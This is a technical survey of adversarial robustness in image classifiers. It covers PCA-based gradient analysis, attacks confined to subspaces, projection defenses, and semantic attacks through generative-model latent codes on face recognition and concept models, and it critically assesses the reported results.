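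The smallest adversarial perturbations that Li and colleagues found had almost the same shares as the gradients. The length of such a perturbation estimates the classifier's margin, the distance from an image to the nearest change of label. One can also measure the margin along a single component. For a linear classifier, this is the absolute value of the score divided by |g·vₖ|. The moves of 8 and 2 units in the four-pixel example are margins of this kind.

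Leaking was severe before training, fell to its lowest level after the first pass through the images, and then grew steadily. Li and colleagues conclude that networks first learn from broad variation and later learn finer patterns that improve accuracy but reduce robustness. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves a related result for simplified models, but about features inside the model rather than principal components of the pixels. It shows that features with large variation that match the true signal are more robust and are learned early.

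### The same measurement on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also tested eight published ImageNet networks on 1,000 validation images. The first 400 principal components contain 90% of the energy of these images.

| Network | Accuracy | Gradient in first 400 components | Mean L_2 length of smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 76.9% | 1.1% | 0.199 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 2.0% | 0.190 |
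| ResNet-152 | 75.1% | 2.1% | 0.306 |
| VGG-16 | 69.4% | 1.8% | 0.262 |
| Denoiser ensemble | 78.7% | 1.4% | 0.540 |
| Trained on attacks made for other networks | 76.4% | 3.7% | 1.084 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 60.2% | 14.5% | 1.952 |
| The same, with denoising layers | 63.9% | 15.2% | 2.332 |

A share of 1% or 2% is far below 90% but still above chance. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has 150,528 values, so a random direction would have only about 0.27% of its squared length in the first 400 components. The gradients of the four ordinary networks exceed that share by a factor of four or more, and those of the adversarially trained networks exceed it by a factor of about 55. The CIFAR-10 gradients, in contrast, have a smaller share in the leading components than chance would give. In the ImageNet case, "leaking" therefore means that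 gradients are less concentrated in the leading components than images are, which is a much weaker claim than that they preferentially point away from the manifold.

The square root of the 400-component share predicted the average length of the smallest attack with an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for a more familiar indicator, the reciprocal of the gradient's length. With only eight networks, this difference means little, and both figures depend heavily on the two adversarially trained networks at the far end of the range. The relation is weaker among the other networks. For example, the denoiser ensemble has a lower share than three of the ordinary networks, but the smallest attacks on it are about twice as long. When Li and colleagues used the first 6,351 components instead of 400, R² dropped to 0.32.

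### Low-variance attacks without a classifier

If networks trained on the same data share weak directions, an attacker might find those directions from the data alone. *Principal Component Adversarial Example* (2020) tests this by using PCA to construct adversarial examples without a trained classifier. It attributes adversarial examples to changes perpendicular to the tangent plane of the data manifold, and uses PCA to find such changes. The resulting images transferred between networks as well as, and sometimes better than, images from attacks that used a classifier. They also withstood defenses better than images from earlier attacks.

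This would explain why adversarial examples made for one network so often fool another, a pattern Szegedy and colleagues had already observed. The data determine which directions have little variance, so every network trained on those data could wrongly rely on the same ones. But the success of attacks along these directions does not show that classifiers are robust to perturbations along the leading components.

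*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) sorts the components by usefulness instead of variance. A component's usefulness is how much it contributes to correct classification by a linear model, minus a penalty for the attack. The paper then limits attacks to the components above or below a cutoff, which it sets by hand so that the low-scoring components account for most of the errors an attack causes. Such a cutoff exists for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Because the cutoff was chosen to produce this result, the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

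### Attacks confined to a subspace

A direct comparison gives two attackers the same L_2 budget and lets one use only the leading components and the other only the last ones. Xiao and colleagues did this with their eigenspace attack, which solves

maximize L(x + c₁v₁ + … + c_q v_q, y) over all c with c₁² + … + c_q² ≤ ε²

The attacker chooses the coefficients c of the class-wise components. Using the last q components instead gives the opposite attack.

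The accuracy of an ordinary Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell to 12% when the attack used the first 500 principal components, to 22% when it used the last 500, and to 5.27% when it used all 3,072. The network was therefore more vulnerable along the leading components in this comparison, but about a sixth of the dimensions at either end was enough to make it misclassify most images. The published comparison covers only the two ends. Attacks on 500 components from the middle, or on a random 500-dimensional subspace, would show whether either end is unusual.

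The paper's figures for adversarially trained networks are less reliable. The text gives an accuracy of 58.74% under attack in the last 1,000 components and 66.43% in the first 1,000. The heading above these numbers gives the opposite order, so the labels have probably been swapped. Both figures are lower than the 73.22% that the text reports under an unrestricted attack. At equal budgets, an unrestricted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a restricted one, because it can use any perturbation the restricted one can. Either the budgets differed, the unrestricted attack was too weak, or one of the numbers is wrong.

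The accuracies on unaltered images also look swapped, with 92.14% for ordinary training and 95.71% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is lower with adversarial training, as usual, at 67.18% compared with 80.34% for ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues, writing in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025, claim that the leading components remain the weaker group after adversarial training, but this needs a clearer experiment.

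### How both results can hold

Li and colleagues appear to have found weakness outside the leading components, and Xiao and colleagues inside them, but much of this conflict comes from which components each group compared. Li and colleagues compared the first few hundred with all the rest, a far larger set. Xiao and colleagues compared the first 500 with the last 500 and left out the 2,072 in between.

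The Wide-ResNet figures from the first study allow a rough prediction for the second. The first 300 components hold 5.6% of the gradient and the next 500 hold 29.6%. If that 29.6% is spread evenly, the first 500 components hold about 17%. If the remaining 64.8% is spread evenly over the other 2,272 components, the last 500 hold about 14%. The two groups should then be about equally weak, though an attacker would do slightly better with the first 500. This is close to what Xiao and colleagues found, although their network differed and they computed components separately for each class.

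Whether a classifier fails along a group of components also depends on the attack budget. Li and colleagues found that the smallest successful attack on the ordinary Wide-ResNet had a median length of 0.100. An attack restricted to components with 17% of the gradient would need about 2.4 times that length, or 0.24, and one restricted to the first 300 components would need about 0.42. Both are below the usual L_2 budget of 0.5, so a group of components can be much more robust than the rest and still fail a standard test on most images.

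These estimates also suggest that an attack on the first 500 components does most of its work near the end of that range. Of the 17% share, about two thirds belongs to components 301 to 500. A theorem by Xiao and colleagues has the same implication for Gaussian data. The extra loss from an attack on the first q components is at least of the order

1 / (λ_q L)²

where λ_q is the smallest eigenvalue in the group and L is the price the attacker pays for distance. The bound depends on the least variable component the attacker may use. In photographs, components this far down are fine patterns without a stable meaning. An accuracy of 12% under a 500-component attack is thus poor evidence that a change of lighting would fool the network, since lighting would occupy only the first few components, if any.

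Researchers often call the two groups "on-manifold" and "off-manifold", which makes the results look more contradictory than they are. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) assumed a low-dimensional manifold and found that regular adversarial examples leave it. Attacks that stay on the manifold can still succeed, because this finding only shows which route is shortest for an unrestricted attacker. It is also doubtful that all CIFAR-10 components after the 500th are off the manifold, because a network can classify well from those components alone.

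All these comparisons measure the size of attacks in L_2, and that choice strongly affects the answer. Under the earlier assumption about pixel values, the first 16 components hold 72% of the variance and have a typical standard deviation of about 2.9. A step of 0.5 is therefore about a sixth of a standard deviation along one of them, but about 80 standard deviations along one of the last 1,024 components. If attacks were instead limited to one standard deviation per component, the classifier would almost certainly be more vulnerable along the leading components, though many of those steps might also change the correct label.

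### Training against one kind of attack

If the two kinds of direction are separate weaknesses, a network trained to withstand attacks along one should remain vulnerable to attacks along the other. Xiao and colleagues tested this with ordinary PGD and with an attack that alters a generative model's internal code, which the model then decodes into an image. On average, the second attack's changes were concentrated along the leading principal components. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

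| Training | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Against PGD | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| Against the latent-space attack | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| Against both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

Neither kind of training helped much against the other attack, but training on both kinds of image kept nearly all the benefit of each. On MNIST, each network's accuracy differed even more between the two attacks. The PGD-trained network scored 95.51% under PGD and 15.53% under the latent-space attack, while the network trained on the latent-space attack scored 2.11% under PGD and 96.78% under the latent-space attack. Combined training was less successful on ImageNet, where it reached 20.53% against the latent-space attack, compared with 27.53% for training on that attack alone.

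One explanation comes from the Gaussian model, in which adversarial training in L_2 makes a classifier act as if the data varied more, with the smallest eigenvalues increasing most in proportion. Xiao and colleagues proved that training against their latent-space attack enlarges the leading eigenvalues instead. They then attacked trained networks and computed the eigenvalues of the resulting images. Compared with the original data, the smallest eigenvalues were larger for the PGD-trained network, and the largest were larger for the network trained against the latent-space attack. The same pattern appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

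The accuracy table does not isolate the effect of direction, however. The latent-space attack has no limit on pixel distance, so it can include changes that a network trained for a norm ball was not meant to withstand. The generative model for CIFAR-10 was also weak. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to its latent code produced blurred images, and this blur may account for some of the drop to 8.51%. Testing the classifier on images that the model had decoded without any attack would separate the effect of the blur from that of the attack.

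Adversarial training with the eigenspace attack avoids both problems because it keeps the perturbed images inside the norm ball and uses no generative model. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks in the first 100 components gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 96.17%. If the reported accuracies were indeed swapped, this is about half a percentage point better than ordinary training. This training did not make the network robust to unrestricted PGD.

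On CIFAR-100, training against attacks in the last 3,000 components gave an accuracy of 42.89% under unrestricted PGD. Full adversarial training reached 43.92% according to the main text but 24.60% according to the appendix. If the main text is right, leaving out the first 72 components lowered accuracy by only about one point. These components are the most likely to correspond to features people can name, and training against them seems to add almost nothing to robustness in the norm ball.

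### Searching for a network's own weak components

A component's variance only roughly predicts whether a network is weak along it, since two networks trained on the same images can rely on different components. *Network Robustness to PCA Perturbations* therefore searches for each network's strong features, along which perturbations leave its answer stable, and its weak features, along which they easily change its answer to a wrong one. Neighborhoods built from strong features were on average 1.8 times larger than standard ones, and the network remained robust throughout them. Attacks along weak features needed at least 8.7 times fewer queries than competing attacks.

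A black-box attacker who estimates a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time needs 3,072 queries for a single CIFAR-10 estimate. An attacker who instead changes one principal component at a time, using 50 components, needs only 50 queries. This attacker can't search directions outside those 50 components, but that matters little if the classifier is vulnerable along some of the 50.

The larger neighborhoods need more cautious interpretation, because the search selects directions in which the network is already stable. The factor of 1.8 applies to those directions and does not mean that the network withstands changes 1.8 times as large in general. It would be useful to an engineer who needs robustness in those particular directions.

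### Removing components as a defense

The early belief that attacks depend on late components suggested an obvious defense, which is to remove them. The classifier first replaces an image x with its projection onto the leading K components,

Px = μ + s₁v₁ + … + s_K v_K

where s₁ to s_K are the image's scores, and then classifies Px. Any change outside those components disappears before the classifier sees it.

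This can work very well against an attacker who doesn't know about the projection. If only 4% of a perturbation's squared length lies in the retained components, the projection reduces its length to a fifth. But an attacker who does know can run PGD on the whole system, projection included. Because the projection is a fixed linear step, gradients pass through it and lie within the retained subspace, so the attacker uses the entire perturbation budget on components that the projection keeps. An attack designed with the defense in mind is called adaptive.

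Carlini and Wagner ran adaptive attacks on a defense by Bhagoji and colleagues, which gave a small network only each MNIST digit's scores on the first K principal components. They trained 26 versions, with K from 9 to 784. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring changes nearly three times as large as the version with all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images, was both more robust and more accurate.

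The network design might have caused this, so Carlini and Wagner tested a variant that converts the scores back into an image and passes it to a convolutional network. It reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components but was no more robust than the same kind of network without PCA. They concluded that limiting an attacker to the first components is not an effective defense.

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, found that a simple PCA-based defense was very successful against the Carlini-Wagner attack but less so against the fast gradient sign method, although Carlini-Wagner is by far the stronger attack on an undefended network. This is likely because Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images end up barely across the decision boundary and a small correction can bring them back. The fast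 gradient sign method always uses its full perturbation budget and overshoots the boundary. High accuracy against minimal changes is therefore weak evidence of robustness to slightly larger ones.

### Changing the training images instead

Li and colleagues used PCA only during training. They projected the training images onto the first d components and, in a second version, also added random noise along the next ten components, with ten times the natural standard deviation. Because the noise is unrelated to the label, the network learns to ignore those directions. At test time the network receives unprojected images, so an attacker has no filter to work around.

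The table gives their results for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10. TRADES is an established form of adversarial training.

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Gradient in first 300 components | Mean L_2 length of smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 4.0% | 0.090 |
| First 800 components | 6.97% | 24.4% | 0.160 |
| First 800 and noise | 8.82% | 46.0% | 0.208 |
| First 300 components | 11.71% | 71.3% | 0.256 |
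| First 300 and noise | 16.53% | 94.2% | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 41.6% | 0.664 |

Projecting onto 800 components takes little compute, and it increased the average length of the smallest attack by almost 80% while adding about one percentage point to the error rate. Gradient leaking seems to be one cause of vulnerability, because reducing it made the network harder to fool.

The last two rows show how much it leaves unexplained. The network trained on 300 components with noise has almost no leaking, meaning that nearly all of its gradient lies in the leading components, yet changes with an average length of 0.308 fool it. Those components must therefore be exploitable. TRADES leaves more than half of the gradient outside them but is more than twice as robust. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not address weakness within the manifold, and that PCA only roughly approximates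 the manifold.

They also combined the projection with a different training loss and tested the result under L_infinity attacks of 8/255. With 300 components, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack was 43.9%, compared with 25.6% for the same loss without projection. With 50 steps, the two figures fell to 29.2% and 9.2%, while an adversarially trained network fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. Because the extra steps cut the projected network's accuracy by a third, 29.2% is probably still above its true robust accuracy.

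### Sparse components

A more recent variant replaces PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component involves only a few pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares the two as preprocessing for a classifier. Under white-box L_infinity attacks, the classifier with sparse PCA remained accurate at perturbation sizes where the one with ordinary PCA collapsed. Accuracy declined more gradually for both under L_2 attacks. Sparsity also helped in black-box tests, but less.

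The difference between the norms follows from how much an attacker can change a single score. If a unit-length component has n nonzero entries, each of size 1/√n, an L_infinity attacker can move each of those pixels by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by n × ε/√n, or ε√n. This is 28ε for a component that covers all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image and 5ε for one that covers 25 pixels. An L_2 attacker can change either score by up to ε, so sparsity has no such advantage under that norm.

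With sparse PCA, as with the other methods, keeping more components makes the classifier more accurate on unaltered images but gives an attacker more directions to exploit. Sparse PCA also limits what a component can represent, since a direction that changes only 25 pixels cannot describe a change of light across the whole image.

The paper gives exact certificates for a linear classifier on top of the sparse components. The prediction cannot change as long as its lead over every other class is larger than the greatest shift the perturbation budget allows. For nonlinear networks, the paper relies on more conservative guarantees from Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the output can change as the input moves. In the experiments, the small nonlinear network showed the same advantage for sparse components under attack.

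## Axes learned by generative models

Moving an image along a straight line in pixel space cannot reproduce the turning of a head or the movement of a lamp. Suppose a row of five pixels has only the first one bright, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the bright dot moves one place to the right, the row becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Going twice as far along the straight line from the first row through the second should move the dot to the third place, but it gives (−1, 2, 0, 0, 0), which is not a valid image. Going half as far gives two dim dots. Edges move across the picture in the same way when a head turns, as do shadows when a lamp moves.

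Generative models can learn such movements from data. The ones in this section have a decoder, or generator, G. This is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. Training adjusts the decoder until its images resemble the training set. An encoder does the opposite and finds a code for a given image. Moving an image along a latent direction takes three steps:

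1. Encode the image x to get its code z.
2. Add t times a unit-length direction u to the code.
3. Decode the result, x′ = G(z + t u).

The attacker still chooses one number, t, and the code moves in a straight line, but the image follows a curve because the decoder is nonlinear. If the code is the position of the bright dot, the dot moves across the row as the code goes from 1 to 5. All four later images are at L_2 distance √2 from the first, so pixel distance does not measure how far the dot has moved.

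PCA is the special case of a linear decoder, which adds multiples of the principal components to the mean image. For a nonlinear decoder, a very short step is still almost straight:

G(z + t u) ≈ G(z) + t J u

Here J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z. The vector Ju is a direction in pixel space, like a principal component, but it differs from image to image. A latent direction that rotates heads can therefore change the appropriate pixels wherever the head is in the frame. The length of Ju also varies, so a fixed perturbation budget in latent space does not correspond to a fixed budget in pixel space.

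### Principal components of latent codes

A code may have hundreds of dimensions, and the decoder does not indicate which directions are useful. *GANSpace* (Härkönen et al., 2020) found useful directions by applying PCA to codes instead of pixels. It used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator learns alongside a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

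In StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, a small network first converts random numbers into a code w of 512 numbers. Härkönen and colleagues sampled many such codes, computed their principal components v₁, v₂, …, and edited images with

w′ = w + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

The method needs no labels. A person moves a slider for each xₖ and names the direction afterwards. BigGAN, another generator, has no learned code of this kind, so the method applies PCA to the output of an early layer and uses regression to find the matching directions in the input.

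Only about the first 20 components changed the viewpoint or layout in the models tested. In one test, keeping the first eight coordinates of a generated cat and randomizing the other 504 changed the cat's appearance and background but left its pose and the camera angle roughly the same. Randomizing the first eight and keeping the rest changed the pose but not the appearance. Using eight random directions instead did not separate pose from appearance in this way.

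Few of these components controlled a single property. In the face model, the second component turned the head but also changed the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds the code into every layer of the generator, so one can apply a component to only some layers. When restricted to the first three layers, the second component turned the head with little other change. The fifth component changed lighting along with age and hairstyle, but restricting it to later layers changed the lighting with less effect on age and hairstyle.

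Some attributes remained entangled even then. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth, probably because the training photographs had the same correlations. If a classifier fails on the sportier car, the new background may be the cause.

The generator also cannot produce some combinations of features. For example, an edit that added wrinkles to adult faces had no significant effect on a child's face. Härkönen and colleagues call such cases "disallowed combinations". A robustness test built on this generator would never include images with these combinations, so a classifier could pass the test and still fail on them.

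Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found GANSpace's edits highly entangled. Replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) improved the separation and quality of the edits. ICA looks for directions along which the data are statistically independent, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated, and these directions need not be at right angles. ICA requires data that do not follow a bell curve, and Härkönen and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's codes meet this condition. It also requires that the causes add up linearly within the code, which remains an assumption.

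### Attributes that people have labeled

With labeled photographs, one can choose named attributes first and then train a generator to edit them. The generator, G(x, a), takes a photograph x and a list of attribute values a, such as the strength of "eyeglasses", and returns the photograph edited to match those values.

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generators of this kind to attack a gender classifier. They searched for attribute values that remove the correct class's lead:

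minimize over a: max(0, score of the correct class − score of the other class)

Both scores are for the edited image G(x, a). Gradients pass back through the classifier and the generator, but the search changes only the few numbers in a. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, in percent, after this search and after the worst of ten random settings.

| Attributes the attacker may change | After the search | After random settings |
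|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Five attributes, different generator | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| Six attributes, different generator | 39.4 | 40.4 |

A single attribute was enough to reduce accuracy to 14%. With five attributes, there appears to be a problem with the search, because it left accuracy at 70.4% while random guessing lowered it to 32.8%. The classifier's true accuracy against those five attributes is therefore at most 32.8%.

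The original label may also be wrong after an edit. In GANSpace's faces, apparent gender changed together with other attributes, so an edit meant to change only the nose could also change apparent gender. Some of the classifier's new predictions might then match what a person would say.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. Their aim was to make one person's photograph match another person's. For each of 17 attributes, mainly expressions and hair colors, the attack proceeds as follows:

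1. The generator changes one attribute, for example from black hair to blond.
2. The attacker takes the generator's internal feature maps for the original and the edited face, f and f_new.
3. The attacker mixes them, entry by entry, as b·f + (1 − b)·f_new, with a separate weight b between 0 and 1 for each entry.
4. The generator decodes the mixture into an image.
5. An optimizer adjusts the weights to minimize the distance between this face and the target person, as measured by the network, plus a penalty for weights that vary abruptly.

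Qiu and colleagues' attack succeeded 67.7% of the time against a real face verification platform, without querying it while preparing the images. Hair color describes only the two endpoints of the edit. Between them, the attacker chooses a separate weight for every entry of the feature map, so the edit can move along many axes. The attack was less effective with a single weight for the attribute, so the high success rate depends partly on this extra freedom and not only on sensitivity to hair color.

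### Generator layers and pairs of photographs

Labels limit a test to attributes that someone thought to list. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, changed unlabeled activations instead, the numbers that one generator layer passes to the next. If h is the output of a layer and G₂ is the rest of the generator, the attack looks for a small change δ that alters the classifier's answer:

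minimize ‖δ‖ such that the label of G₂(h + δ) differs from y

Perturbing early layers changes coarse properties such as shape and location, while perturbing later layers changes finer properties such as texture. State-of-the-art classifiers were not robust to changes at any of these levels. Because the method doesn't use labels, δ has no name, and someone has to look at the images to see what changed.

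Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned the allowed changes from pairs of images of the same scene. During training, an encoder sees both images and records their difference in a code z. A decoder receives the first image and the code, and learns to reproduce the second. Afterwards, the allowed versions of a new image x are all images G(x, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, and the attacker solves

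maximize L(G(x, z), y) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

For lighting, the pairs came from photographs of indoor scenes under different lights. Both pictures in a pair show the same objects, which supports the assumption that the label stays the same. That support is weaker if the decoder produces differences that no pair contained. Held-out pairs also suggest a perturbation budget, the smallest radius that reproduces the differences between their images. Wong and Kolter used their learned sets to train models that were more robust to corruptions and lighting changes and also did better on ordinary data.

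### An attack on face recognition

The most detailed recent test of latent changes is by Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*. Their attack, BoundStyle, makes a face recognition network reject a genuine match. It edits one photograph of a person so that the network no longer matches it with another photograph of the same person, x_e:

minimize sim(F(G(z + δ)), F(x_e)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

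The network F turns each face into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar two lists are. The optimizer works like PGD, but it updates the latent code and projects the result back into an L_2 ball of radius β. The attacker can combine every latent direction, so the allowed set is a norm ball in latent space rather than a segment along one direction. Before the attack, the researchers find a code that closely reproduces the photograph and fine-tune the generator to preserve the person's identity.

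The attack targeted seven networks, using 216 pairs of photographs from the LFW dataset and 156 from VGG-Face. Each network's threshold was set so that it would wrongly accept about 1% of pairs showing different people. At the largest budget, β = 3, the networks still accepted on average 46% of the same-person pairs from LFW and 37% of those from VGG-Face, compared with more than 97% for each network before the attack.

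Shapira and colleagues also asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that these people accepted as the same person, and the percentage that one network, a ResNet, accepted before and after the defensive training described below.

| Budget β | ResNet, LFW | Defended ResNet, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face | Defended ResNet, VGG-Face | People, both datasets |
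|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | about 85 |
| 1 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 | 83.8 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 81.4 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 33.2 |

At every budget, people recognized fewer of the edited faces than the undefended ResNet did. They also did worse on unedited pairs, but the smallest edit reduced their recognition rate by about 20 points, more than it reduced the network's. From β = 2 upward, people judged most genuine pairs to show different people. A network that rejects such a pair may be giving the same answer as most people, so those rows do not show that it was wrong in any ordinary sense.

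Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budgets as stress tests, not realistic conditions. The smallest budget gives the clearest evidence of a weakness, but at that budget the ResNet lost only 5.6 points on LFW and 16 on VGG-Face. Comparing people and networks on the same individual pairs would show how many of these failures are unique to the network.

The defense, StyleAT, fine-tunes a network on three kinds of input: unaltered faces, faces edited by a three-step version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with additional pixel changes of up to 24/255. Against a BoundStyle attacker with full access to the defended network, its largest gain was for RepVGG, which accepted 84.7% of LFW pairs at β = 2, up from 69.4%. On VGG-Face, the ResNet gained less than a point at β = 3. When the attacker prepared the edits on the undefended ResNet, the gain reached 33.3 points. Accuracy on unaltered pairs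 did not fall in the ResNet tests. Training takes about four days on eight GPUs, after roughly nine GPU-days of preparation.

Accepting more edited faces is not always an improvement. If an edit makes someone look like a different person, a network trained to ignore the edit makes the same mistake as the digit classifiers that kept the original label on altered images that people now labeled differently.

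### Principal components of the attack itself

To see what BoundStyle had changed, Shapira and colleagues collected its latent perturbations at β = 3 and computed their principal components. They looked at the five faces with the highest scores on each component and named the change they saw:

| Component | Visible change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Older appearance, thinner hair, beard growth |
| 2 | Different lighting and nose shape |
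| 3 | Younger appearance, smoother skin |
| 4 | Different head pose |
| 5 | Slightly different face width |

Unlike the components of raw photographs, these components describe changes that help an attacker, and each has a readable name. This suggests that the network is sensitive to age, lighting and pose. But the second component mixes lighting with nose shape, and two components involve age. The faces also show the complete attack, which includes movement along all the other components. Checking a name would require moving randomly chosen faces along that component alone and decoding the results.

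### Hidden noise and reconstruction error

An attack that edits images with a generator can still succeed for reasons unrelated to meaning. Shapira and colleagues found this in DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in steps. DiffPrivate's images contain faint pixel noise as well as visible edits. Simple filters such as JPEG compression, which mostly remove fine detail, raised a network's accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate and by at most 6 against BoundStyle.

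BoundStyle's changes were also smoother than DiffPrivate's. More than 90% of their energy was in coarse patterns, below a spatial frequency of about 15, while the same share of DiffPrivate's energy was spread over frequencies up to about 30. BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per image, compared with 79.1 for DiffPrivate.

Coarse patterns alone do not make a change semantic, however. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change the latent codes of ImageNet photographs. Their perturbations were concentrated in even coarser patterns than those of the pixel attacks they compared. But eight people who saw the images one at a time, and were asked whether each was original or modified, judged 19.0% of the attacked images to be original, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. The researchers did not ask what the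 images showed, so the results measure how visible the changes were, not whether the images still matched their labels.

The Latent Transfer Attack optimizes the whole code, without selecting any axis:

minimize −L(G(z), y) + λ × (average amount by which pixel changes exceed ε)

The researchers average the loss L over random resizing and cropping, so that the attack also works on networks that prepare images differently. They compute the loss with one network and test the resulting images on others. Images made with a ResNet-50 fooled nine networks 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. The advantage was larger on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer whose design is very different from a ResNet's, where the rates were 71.3% and 49.5%.

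The pixel limit ε was 16/255, but the attack only penalizes larger changes and does not forbid them. The paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of average pixel error, of 22.26 decibels. An image whose pixels all stay within 16/255 cannot score below

20 log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.0 decibels

The reported average corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255, so the attack often exceeded its nominal limit. Comparisons with attacks that obey a strict limit are therefore less informative.

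Encoding and decoding also change an image before any attack begins. The total change has two parts:

x′ − x = [G(z′) − G(z)] + [G(z) − x]

Here z is the original code and z′ is the attacked one. The first bracket is the intended edit, and the second is reconstruction error. Shaar and colleagues measured the effect of reconstruction error by decoding the original codes without an attack, and the average "success rate" was already 10.2%. This is far below 89.9%, so reconstruction error does not explain the main result, but it could account for much of a weaker attack's success. A fair test would count only images that the classifier still labels correctly after reconstruction.

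SemanticAdv's generator does not reproduce a face exactly even when no attribute changes. To reduce this error before the attack, Qiu and colleagues search for a substitute input whose output matches the original photograph, then edit the substitute.

### Flipping named concepts

Images that the generator created have no reconstruction error. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used such images to test whether concept bottleneck models are more robust. These classifiers first estimate named attributes, such as a bird's wing color, and then predict the label from those estimates. Because people can read the estimates, some researchers had expected that irrelevant changes would not affect the models' predictions.

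Zhang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier on a dataset of 200 bird species and on RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes. They either added random noise of size ε to the latent code or switched a chosen number of concepts on or off before the generator produced the image. The table shows the percentage of predicted labels that changed.

| Change | Birds, ordinary | Birds, concept model | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, concept model |
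|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, ε = 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ten concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.22 | 6.13 |

The concept model was slightly less stable on birds at every budget, but only the difference for five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The classes mattered far more than the type of model. When Zhang and colleagues added five classes that resembled the original ones to RIVAL-10, the ordinary classifier's rate at ε = 0.8 rose from 0.02% to 12.8%. Adding dissimilar classes had a much smaller effect.

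A changed prediction in this experiment may be correct. The reference label is the answer both models gave before the change, but wing color or bill shape can be what separates two bird species, so changing five of the 15 concepts may also change the right answer. The near-zero rates on RIVAL-10 are easier to interpret because flipping a few attributes is less likely to turn one of its classes into another.

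The concept model did better than the ordinary one when an attacker changed the latent code and worse when the attacker changed the concepts. The researchers also computed statistical guarantees against concept flips. For birds, these covered fewer than 0.01 flips per image on average, so almost no image was guaranteed against even one. For RIVAL-10, the guarantees covered up to about three flips.

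### Tests written in ordinary language

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) specifies each change to an image with a written instruction instead of a numerical axis. An engineer states a requirement, for example that a self-driving car must not accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead in its lane. The engineer also lists features that should not matter, such as that vehicle's color. An image-editing model then changes one feature, and the test checks whether the network still meets the requirement. A second model compares the images that caused failures with their originals and suggests a more specific cause, which the next round tests.

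They applied this to a driving network, a NASA rover and a network that detects rocks on Mars, with 1,000 edited images per feature. When the vehicle ahead became green, the car broke one driving rule in 39.7% of tests. Changing the background lighting caused failures in 19.2% and 29.1% of tests for two other driving rules. Changing the lighting and the traffic light pole together raised the 29.1% failure rate to 51.3%. For the Mars network, dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests and sun glare caused none.

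On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. This figure excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that had produced no failures in the first round, so it overstates how often the networks failed across all the combinations the researchers tried.

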